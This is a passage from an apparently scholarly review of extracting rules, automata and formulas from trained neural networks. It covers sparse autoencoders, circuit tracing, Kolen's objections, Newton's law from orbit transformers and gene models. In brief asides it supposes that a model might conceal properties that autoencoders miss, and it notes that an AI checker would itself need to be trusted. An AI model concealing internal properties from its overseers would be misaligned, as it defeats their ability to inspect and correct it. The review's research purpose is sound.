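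A longer description also needs more checks. Thrun's robot-arm network needed 10,000 rules to cover 84 percent of its inputs, and each rule had to pass its own test. Wurm showed that it is hard to tell whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it determines the answer for every input. Thrun's interval method was an earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, though Wurm knew of none. It avoids trying every pattern, but leaves some true rules unconfirmed as a result.

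Most researchers test rules on samples instead. To be 95 percent confident that a rule fails on fewer than one in a million of the inputs that meet its condition, they need to test about three million such inputs, chosen at random, and find no failures. A network can easily process that many. But the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and it can't exclude a rare exception.

### How much current tools explain

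Current tools can describe models far larger than any that rule-extraction researchers studied. The best-known measurements suggest that these descriptions are long and still leave a lot out.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The 16 million features therefore missed much of what the model was using, even though they covered only one point in the network.

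Circuit tracing is meant to follow a computation through all of a model's layers. It uses transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes while keeping only a few features active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with transcoders. The replacement model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original about half the time. If matches on successive tokens were independent, the two models would agree on ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement match the original exactly. These terms contain whatever the features missed, and nobody has interpreted them.

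In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. "Satisfying" is the researchers' own judgement, so the figure can't be compared with a fidelity score. These results may improve with larger dictionaries, but larger dictionaries also make the description longer.

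### Leaving the search and the reading to AI

The argument so far depends on the reader being human. But AI systems can now search for features, name them and read millions of descriptions, so it may no longer matter if a description is too long for any person to read.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested much of this process on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They showed a language model five short stretches of protein, four of which activated a given feature, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model was right at least half the time for 17 of 141 features. But a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was correct slightly more often overall (36.3 percent, against 34.3), and it also reached the 50 percent threshold on 16 of those 17 features. The language model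 seemed to rely on repeated amino acids more than on any deeper biological pattern.

The language model also wrote a description of each feature, which Jedryszek and Crook checked against databases of known protein features. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acids. Eleven of the 16 testable claims about biological context held up, including one about a feature that responds to a known three-amino-acid motif. Some of the other five may have failed only because there was too little data. A reader with only the descriptions could not have known which ones to doubt. Even the successful descriptions show only what activates a feature. Jedryszek and Crook point out that it would take an intervention to find out whether Boltz-1 uses the feature.

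The automated judge also needed checking. On features with known answers, it was 17 percent accurate when it could write only 16 tokens, which is worse than guessing, and 97 percent accurate when it could write 512.

Automation therefore removes much of the work of finding a description, at least when a good one will do and it needn't be the shortest. It doesn't make a complete description any shorter. An AI system may be able to read all of it, but people will then rely on a summary, which can omit or misstate things just as an extracted rule can.

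An AI system can help check rules by proposing interventions and running thousands of them. It may also find a proof that a rule holds, which a simple program can then check, as already happens with mathematical proofs millions of lines long. But if NP and coNP are different, as most theorists believe, some true rules about networks have no short proof.

This matters most for claims about latent knowledge, which must be checked against the model itself. If another AI system does the checking, people also need reasons to trust that system.

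## Descriptions produced by the extraction method itself

Part of a description's structure can come from the extraction method rather than the network, even when the description matches the network on every test. Researchers first argued about this in the 1990s while extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks. The same problem has since appeared in work on sparse autoencoders and circuits.

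### Extracting machines from recurrent networks

A finite-state machine, or automaton, looks up its next state in a table, using its current state and the symbol it has just read. It accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked "accept". For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It switches state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts the string if it finishes in "even".

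In a recurrent network, the activations of the hidden units serve as the state. After reading each symbol, the network computes new activations from that symbol and the previous activations. To extract a machine, researchers ran the network on many strings, recorded the activations as points in space, and grouped nearby points into clusters. Each cluster became a state of the machine. If reading a 1 took the network from a point in cluster A to a point in cluster B, the machine moved from A to B on a 1.

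The match is imperfect because activations vary continuously. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, noted that networks often drift from one state's region into another's, especially on strings longer than those used in training. To reduce this drift, they clustered the activations during training too, and their networks made fewer errors on new strings. But this changes the network being studied, as Craven's training penalty did.

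### Nearby points with different futures

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) raised two objections to extracting machines by clustering. The first is that points in the same cluster may not represent the same state. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, but clustering groups points by how close together they are now. Some networks are sensitive to initial conditions, which means that the distance between nearby points grows exponentially until they are spread over everything the network can reach.

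A simplified version of one of Kolen's examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step, and drops any whole-number part. The output is A if the number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting from 0.20, the numbers are 0.20, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, so the outputs are AABBAA. Starting from 0.21, they are 0.21, 0.42, 0.84, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.72, so the outputs are AABBAB. The two starting points look like the same state for five outputs, but the sixth differs. Finer clusters can only delay this difference. If the second starting point is 0.201, the outputs first differ at the tenth step.

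Kolen found the same behaviour in a network with three recurrent units. A thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 began to give different outputs at the seventh step and had spread across the network's whole range by the fiftieth. A program that treated them as one state would record more than one successor for that state, even though the network is deterministic. Kolen thought it was probably intractable to distinguish a machine with a few states and unpredictable transitions from a predictable one with a great many states.

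### A wheel read in two ways

Kolen's second objection is that the observer's choice of regions can supply the structure. Imagine a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer notes its position at regular intervals, writing r if it is in the right half (0 to 180 degrees) and l if it is in the left. Suppose the dot starts at 10 degrees and turns 100 degrees between readings. The first 18 readings are:

rrll rrll rll rrll rrl

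The sequence then repeats. The spaces separate what Kolen calls sentences, each a run of r's followed by a run of l's. Slower wheels produce longer runs, but within a sentence the numbers of r's and l's never differ by more than one.

Kolen then considers the language made up of the sentences from wheels of many different speeds. No finite-state machine can recognise it, because runs can be of any length and a machine with a fixed set of states can only count up to a fixed limit. A machine with a stack can recognise it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. Languages that a stack machine can recognise are called context-free.

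Now suppose the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. The same dot at the same moments gives:

rrcl rcll rcl rccl rcl

Across all speeds, the three runs in a sentence still differ in length by at most one. A single stack can't check this, because matching the c's against the r's uses up the record needed to check the l's. The language is now context-sensitive, which is a more complex class, although the wheels are the same.

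Both sequences accurately record where the dot was, but they don't show that the wheel itself has a context-free or context-sensitive grammar. The example is a weaker objection to extraction from a single network, because a wheel turning at one speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three regions. The higher complexity appears only when Kolen pools many wheels.

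### When the machine is really there

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, answered the first objection for an important class of networks by proving that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its activations to mimic the states of the smallest machine that can perform it. The textbook chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* specifies that the computation must be robust, roughly meaning that small disturbances to the activations don't change the result. Each of the machine's states then has its own separate region, and from any point in that region the network gives the same outputs as the machine would from that state. Points in one region therefore have the same future behaviour, as Kolen's definition requires.

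Casey's theorem applies only if the network is performing a finite-state computation, and the training data can't show whether it is. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a practical test. They trained networks with two hidden units on seven standard languages of 0s and 1s, divided the space of activations into a 200 by 200 grid, and extracted a machine. They then repeated the extraction with a 500 by 500 grid. If the network behaves like a finite-state machine, a finer grid shouldn't keep revealing more states.

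One network was trained to reject any string containing 000. When it already classified all its training strings correctly, the coarse grid gave 2,052 states and the fine grid 7,248. After more training, both grids gave the same four-state machine. The change happened in a single training step that barely altered the weights. Three of the seven networks also learned every example but never made this change, even after 10,000 passes through the training data. For one of them, the coarse grid gave 341 states and the fine grid 881. A researcher using only one grid would have extracted a machine from this network with no sign that it was an artefact of the resolution. Blair and Pollack describe their test as strong evidence, not proof.

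A later method builds the machine from differences in the network's behaviour. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used an algorithm called L*, which selects particular strings and learns a machine from the network's classifications of them. A second program compares the machine L* proposes with a rough clustering of the network's activations. If the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on it. If the result shows that the proposed machine was wrong, L* learns from the counterexample. Otherwise, the clustering was too coarse, and the program splits a cluster.

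Every state in the final machine therefore corresponds to an actual difference in how the network classifies strings. This answers Kolen's first objection and much of the second, because the clusters only help to find counterexamples. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, the method usually found machines of 10 or 11 states within 30 seconds. Dividing each activation's range in half beforehand often gave more than 60,000 states, and the extraction was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

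The method also uncovered mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net".

The researcher still chooses the form of the description. When Weiss and colleagues trained networks on balanced brackets, each machine L* proposed could handle brackets only up to a certain nesting depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. Recognizing brackets nested to any depth requires a stack, so L* could only produce increasingly large finite approximations. The method doesn't guarantee that the last one is equivalent to the network.

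Kolen conceded that these objections don't matter to an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and will throw the network away, which Zhou would call extraction *using* networks. The objections still apply in full to claims about latent knowledge.

### Features found in random networks

A network can contain structure that training didn't put there. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted machines from a network that predicted the next word in simple sentences. They grouped the activations of its thousand recurrent units into states. Those units had random weights that never changed, and training affected only the later layers. The method could still build states because the random units kept a trace of the words they had received.

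In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In a control, they replaced each token's input with fresh noise every time the token appeared. A separate language model explained each sampled feature, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

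For the largest model, the explanations scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. Smaller models showed a clearer gap in favour of training. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, so an explanation such as "active on this word" can be correct, but it describes the input text rather than anything the model learned. In trained models, features in deeper layers were less tied to particular tokens. This didn't happen in the random models, and the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference.

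In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. They tested three versions. The first fixed each feature's direction at random, the second fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and the third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

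The third version is only partly random. Training could adjust each direction as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so up to 36 percent of its squared length could be learned. The comparison is therefore better evidence that high scores are easy to get than that autoencoders learn nothing.

A second experiment tested more directly what autoencoders find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 percent. They found the most common features and missed most of the rest. Autoencoders are therefore especially likely to miss properties that a model represents only rarely, which might include those it conceals.

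Even a correct account of when a feature is active may not show what the feature does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed that probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, predictions based on how features varied with the output got the direction of such effects right in only 17 to 35 percent of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small internal changes, were right in 91 to 97 percent.

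### Many explanations of one network

Interventions are a stronger test than scores based on activity, but they can also succeed because of the method. In one common approach, researchers start with an algorithm that might explain the network. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. They need a map that locates the variable among the activations, and they usually fit it to data.

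Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, such maps scored 100 percent when matching language models with random weights to an algorithm for completing sentences with the right person's name, although those models could not do the task. The map was supplying the algorithm, much as the observer's regions supplied the grammar of the wheel. Requiring the map to be linear avoids this problem but may miss information that a model stores in another form. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity required of the map still gives some information about the network.

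Stricter criteria can still leave many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. The researchers then interpreted each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total.

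They also started from two candidate algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for each in the network. They found 159 ways to map the algorithms onto the network that passed every intervention, including mappings for both algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

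In these figures, descriptions at different levels don't count as incompatible. One engineer can describe a chip as adding two numbers while another lists its voltages, and both can be right. Similarly, the rules, the m-of-n condition and the decision tree for Craven's five-input network all describe the same function. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm they describe or where in the network they place it.

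*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same network. The network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour, in which case each explanation describes something real but none is complete. More targeted interventions can help reveal this. Alternatively, the evidence may be too weak to choose between the explanations, most of which are wrong. The explanations fitted to Sutter and colleagues' random models are worse than either, because the algorithm was supposed to explain how the models performed a task, and they could not perform it.

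Méloux and colleagues point out that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters, though, if two explanations fit equally well and only one includes a representation that the code is flawed.

### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about networks they chose for being easy to understand. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied one-hidden-layer networks that had learned to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five or six items. The networks made no errors on the test cases, and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly.

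Stander and colleagues concluded that hidden units sort permutations into classes called cosets. In the simplest case, the two classes are even and odd permutations, which take an even or odd number of swaps. Combining two permutations gives an odd result only if exactly one of them is odd. In their example, a unit receives 1 if the first permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, plus −1 if the second is even and 1 if it is odd. The sum is 0 if both are of the same type, 2 if only the second is odd, and −2 if only the first is odd. The unit's ReLU function turns −2 into 0, so the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to detect that case.

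Other units do much the same for facts such as whether the result puts a particular item in a particular position. Five items give 25 such facts, which together identify the result. Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions.

Chughtai and colleagues had earlier studied the same kind of network on the same task and reported a different algorithm. Their analysis relied on the group Fourier transform, which breaks a function of permutations into standard components. Some of those components describe functions that are constant across permutations that agree on a few items, and a coset unit's inputs are constant in the same way. The two accounts could therefore share more than their conclusions suggest, but Stander and colleagues present them as different algorithms. They report that working out why the interpretations diverged took extensive effort, and that even in such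 a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident of one's conclusions.

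## Accurate prediction without a general law

Both sides in the dispute over group multiplication assumed that the networks had learned a compact, general algorithm. People who hope to get new science out of models often make a similar assumption that if a model predicts better than we can, it must contain a law we don't know. Planetary motion is a good test of this assumption because we already know the law. If a network predicts orbits almost perfectly, researchers can try to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it.

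### Searching for a formula

Physicists usually want an equation rather than a list of if-then rules. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a function's outputs from its inputs. The user supplies example inputs and outputs and a list of permitted operators, such as addition, multiplication or sine. When the function is a trained network, the formula is a model extracted from that network, just as a list of rules would be.

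There are far too many possible formulas to try them all. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, point out that M symbols can form M^L strings of length L, so ten symbols allow ten billion strings of length ten. Search programs therefore generate some candidates, keep the best, and alter and combine those to make new ones. A program called PySR scores each formula against the next simpler one:

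score = gain in accuracy / increase in complexity

Complexity depends on the number of terms and operators. If four extra symbols reduce the error by 8 units, the longer formula scores 2. If another ten symbols reduce it by only 5 more, the next formula scores 0.5. The program therefore favours formulas that reduce the error a lot for each symbol they add.

Symbolic regression returns its best candidate even if no short formula fits, and different programs can return different formulas. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) gives an example where the true equation combines x₁ with the arctangent of x₀. PySR returned nested sines plus an exponential, another program returned a cubic, and five of the programs left out x₁. Only the paper's own system found the equation, but the example was meant to illustrate that system.

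### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems in which planets orbit a star according to Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved, by a factor of about 6,000 one step ahead and about 1,000 when predicting 100 steps ahead.

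In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions accurately without Newton's law, by treating each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². His law also applies to many problems besides predicting orbits.

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's account. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one doesn't read activations. It has four steps:

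1. Choose the facts that should determine the answer, called the state. For an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, using a different rule for each dataset.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs. If the model organises its inputs by state, the copies should treat inputs with similar states alike and tell apart inputs with different states.

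For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The same test on the board game Othello suggests a reason. The state here is the board, and different sequences of moves can produce the same board. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 percent of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The second score fell to 0.46 for different boards that allow the same next moves. The model was trained to predict the next move, which doesn't require distinguishing those boards.

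A model can score low on this test and still have learned something about the state from training. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 at telling boards apart, higher than the trained one. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit transformer to output the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two points from each of 1,000 others. They ran PySR on 1,000 of its predictions for the remaining points in those other systems, and repeated this with five random samples, which they called galaxies. In the formulas, m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them:

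| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula for Galaxy 2 is nearly constant. In the formula for Galaxy 3, a tiny change in the planet's mass can move the result from one end of its range to the other.

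Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set. More likely, no short formula fitted the model's predictions, so the search returned a different poor fit each time.

Vafa and colleagues also ran the search on a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it could find the right answer. The comparison model made each prediction by looking up the two most similar training cases and using their forces. It contained no formula for gravity, but its predictions were accurate enough for the search to find one. A correct formula therefore does not prove that the model had the law in any compact form.

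### Newton's law with physics built in

Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from a neural network trained on real data. The data came from NASA and covered 30 years of movements of the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network was a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection.

One component computed a vector for each pair of bodies. The program applied that vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then calculated each body's acceleration by adding up the vectors acting on it and dividing the total by a number learned for that body. This is Newton's second law, with the vectors as forces and the learned number as mass. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

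Lemos and colleagues ran PySR on the part of the network that computed the forces, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The highest-scoring of more than 100 million candidate formulas had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did, whereas TREPAN's trees had been less accurate than their networks. Re-estimating the masses with the formula reduced their average error from about 9.1 percent to 1.6 percent.

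The result depended heavily on what the researchers built in. They say it was possible only because they assumed Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. Their design also put the force in one known place. *SymTorch* (2026) warns that a network without suitable assumptions may spread a single relationship across several components, so that a formula extracted from any one of them means little.

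### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit transformer had failed. They found that much less built-in physics could be enough and identified three design choices that mattered.

The first was how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of a bin's position from the trained model had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud of points. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate the distances that the law of gravitation requires.

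Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but they can let small errors grow when a model predicts many steps ahead, because it uses its own predictions as inputs. The predicted planet can end up falling into the sun or flying away. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the model to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

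Even then, the model mostly learned ellipses. The third choice, how many past positions it could use, determined whether it represented forces as well. Liu and colleagues trained probes to read quantities from its activations, and the best results had these R² values:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

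With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. With two, it has too little information to do that reliably, but it can use the force. For short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

An accurate model restricted to two positions must therefore compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two. Someone studying an unknown system would not know what restriction to impose.

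Selecting the model that best predicted orbits would have meant selecting one with a longer history, which represented forces less precisely. The researchers suggest that longer histories improved prediction because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

The experiment was also simpler than the original. It used one planet at a time and the same gravitational strength throughout, so the model didn't need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula either.

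### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

Fine-tuning may also have damaged what Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the transformer unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. When they instead fine-tuned the whole transformer to output forces, the correlation was 0.05. A linear readout from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had made the force easier to read.

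Internò and colleagues blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. This criticism applies to Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system, but it applies less well to the five formulas, because those came from a model fine-tuned on stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Their evidence for Newton's law is weaker than their evidence of damage. They also ran PySR on the probe's predictions, and the best formula contained 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term. Two simpler candidates contained neither an inverse square nor a mass, and in one the force grew with distance. As with any probe, the probe's success doesn't show that the transformer used the information. *The Objective Decides* (2026) also distinguishes what a model represents from what it uses, for conserved quantities such as energy, and reports that the gap between the two helps to predict how well the model copes with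 unfamiliar conditions.

### A search that can find nothing

If a model contains no compact law, better extraction tools won't find one. Even if a formula is right, it may reflect the network's design as much as the data. A program that always returns a formula can't reveal either problem. When Internò and colleagues studied simulated supernovae, their networks predicted the explosions poorly and the probe could not recover the energy, but the search still returned E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), where P is pressure. They recognised the formula as spurious because they knew the physics.

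Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, used a search that could come back empty. Bao trained networks to predict video of a swinging pendulum, then searched their activations for a quantity that stays constant during each recording but differs between recordings. Without friction, a pendulum's energy behaves this way. The measure was:

ratio = average variation within a recording / total variation

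A ratio of 0 means that the quantity is perfectly conserved, and a ratio near 1 means that it is not conserved at all. For three networks trained on frictionless pendulums, the ratio on held-out data was between 0.003 and 0.012. Bao then trained three more on pendulums with friction, which all end up at rest in the same position and so have no conserved quantity to find. The search still returned a best candidate for each network, but the ratios were between 0.98 and 0.99, so the candidates were not conserved.

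The quantities from the frictionless networks correlated at about 0.97 with the true energy, which the search did not use, but those from untrained networks reached as much as 0.91. Bao got better evidence by adjusting the trained networks' activations as they predicted, to hold the quantity near its starting value. Their errors fell by about 3 percent. Random constraints usually made the errors much larger, although in one of the three networks a few gave smaller errors than the real constraint.

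Scientists looking for an unknown law may have no matched system known to lack it, but they can still insist on a measure that can show failure.

### Genes that are active together

Researchers studying gene regulation have no formula as simple as Newton's to look for in a model. Some genes control others by encoding transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. Two genes may be active together because one controls the other, because a third controls both, or because the same kind of cell needs both. A model can often predict one gene's activity from the other's without representing which of these explanations is true.

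*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Sparse autoencoders produced about 107,000 features across the models' layers. Depending on the model and layer, 29 to 59 percent of features matched known biological groupings, such as genes involved in cell division. Switching off a feature in Geneformer typically affected the matching genes 2.36 times as much as other genes, so the model used at least some of this knowledge.

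Kendiukhov then tested Geneformer with data from experiments that had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases. Of the 100 genes, 48 code for transcription factors with known targets, and the features that changed matched those targets in only 3 of the 48 cases. Geneformer's features usually reflected that the cell had changed, but rarely which genes the factor controls.

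New autoencoders trained on cells from more tissues raised the count only to 5 of 48, with five factors gained and three lost. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself. But both tests used the same kind of autoencoder, which may have missed relevant features, as Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders did on artificial data. Only about 2.5 features responded to each suppressed gene, leaving little to compare with a list of targets. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the database of known targets is incomplete. An earlier study examined the same two models' attention, which controls how information about one gene affects the processing of another. It also found information about which genes are active together, but no distinct information about regulation. This makes Kendiukhov's conclusion more plausible but doesn't prove that the information is absent.

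### Whether larger models are different

One objection is that small models trained on a single kind of data may reveal little about frontier models, which have read physics textbooks and can write and test formulas themselves. Liu and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They got a plain transformer to represent forces by changing a few design choices, so the original failure was not a general limit of transformers.

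Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, along with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on them gave simpler formulas than the orbit transformer's, but did not recover Newton's law. The models had almost certainly seen the law many times in training, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

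The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it provides little evidence about what current models would do. This objection is weaker for specialised models such as Geneformer, which are more like the orbit transformer and which scientists particularly want to learn from. But some findings from specialised models have passed outside tests, so a model can yield useful discoveries even if it has not learned a general law.

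## Scientific findings taken from trained models

Some findings taken from trained models have held up when people tested them outside the model. How strongly each one shows that extraction works depends on what came out of the model, whether anyone already knew it, how much of the model's predictive advantage it kept, who checked it, and whether anyone needed the model to find it. A finding is weak evidence of this if a simple analysis of the same data would have turned it up.

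### Rules for finding promoters

Towell and Shavlik could compare their extracted rules with biologists' account of promoters because they had built that account into the network before training, as 14 rules from the literature. Under these rules, a promoter needed two sites where the protein RNA polymerase binds, about 10 and 35 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and a twist in the DNA that lines up the two sites.

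These rules classified all 53 known promoters and 53 other sequences as non-promoters. They missed the promoters because they required exact matches, and real promoters vary. At each of three important positions in the site nearer the gene, the expected nucleotide is present only about 85 percent of the time. A rule that requires all three would miss about 39 percent of promoters if the positions varied independently.

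The extracted rules accepted partial matches but rejected sequences with certain substitutions. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from four other methods and not significantly less accurate than the network, so they seem to have kept the network's accuracy advantage over those methods. They also did not repeat most of the network's mistakes. On the training sequences, they agreed with the network on 98 percent of those it classified correctly and only 10 percent of those it got wrong.

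Little of this was new to biologists. The rules mostly confirmed the nucleotides the original account had listed, and Towell and Shavlik point out that the rules resemble the weight matrices biologists already used, which add up a score for each position in a sequence. But the trained network ignored the twist, which Towell and Shavlik took as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding sites matter less than biologists had suggested. A program that edits rules directly, without a neural network, also dropped the twist rules.

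That evidence was thin, because all 53 non-promoters came from one stretch of about 1,500 nucleotides. At 57 nucleotides each, they total about 3,000, so many of them must overlap. A rule that doesn't help to separate these sequences may still describe something that matters in a cell. In the same year, Ross and colleagues (1993) reported in *A third recognition element in bacterial promoters* that a stretch rich in A and T, just upstream of the two binding sites, made one promoter about 30 times as active in laboratory experiments. One of the discarded rules had tested for A's in that region. Towell and Shavlik reported no laboratory test of their own, and biologists probably gained a better promoter detector but little new biology.

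### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a network's suggestion is true. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used a network to look for a link between algebraic and geometric descriptions of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone deforms the loop without cutting it. Algebraic invariants include the signature (σ), which is a whole number. Geometric invariants describe the space around the knot and include the volume of that space.

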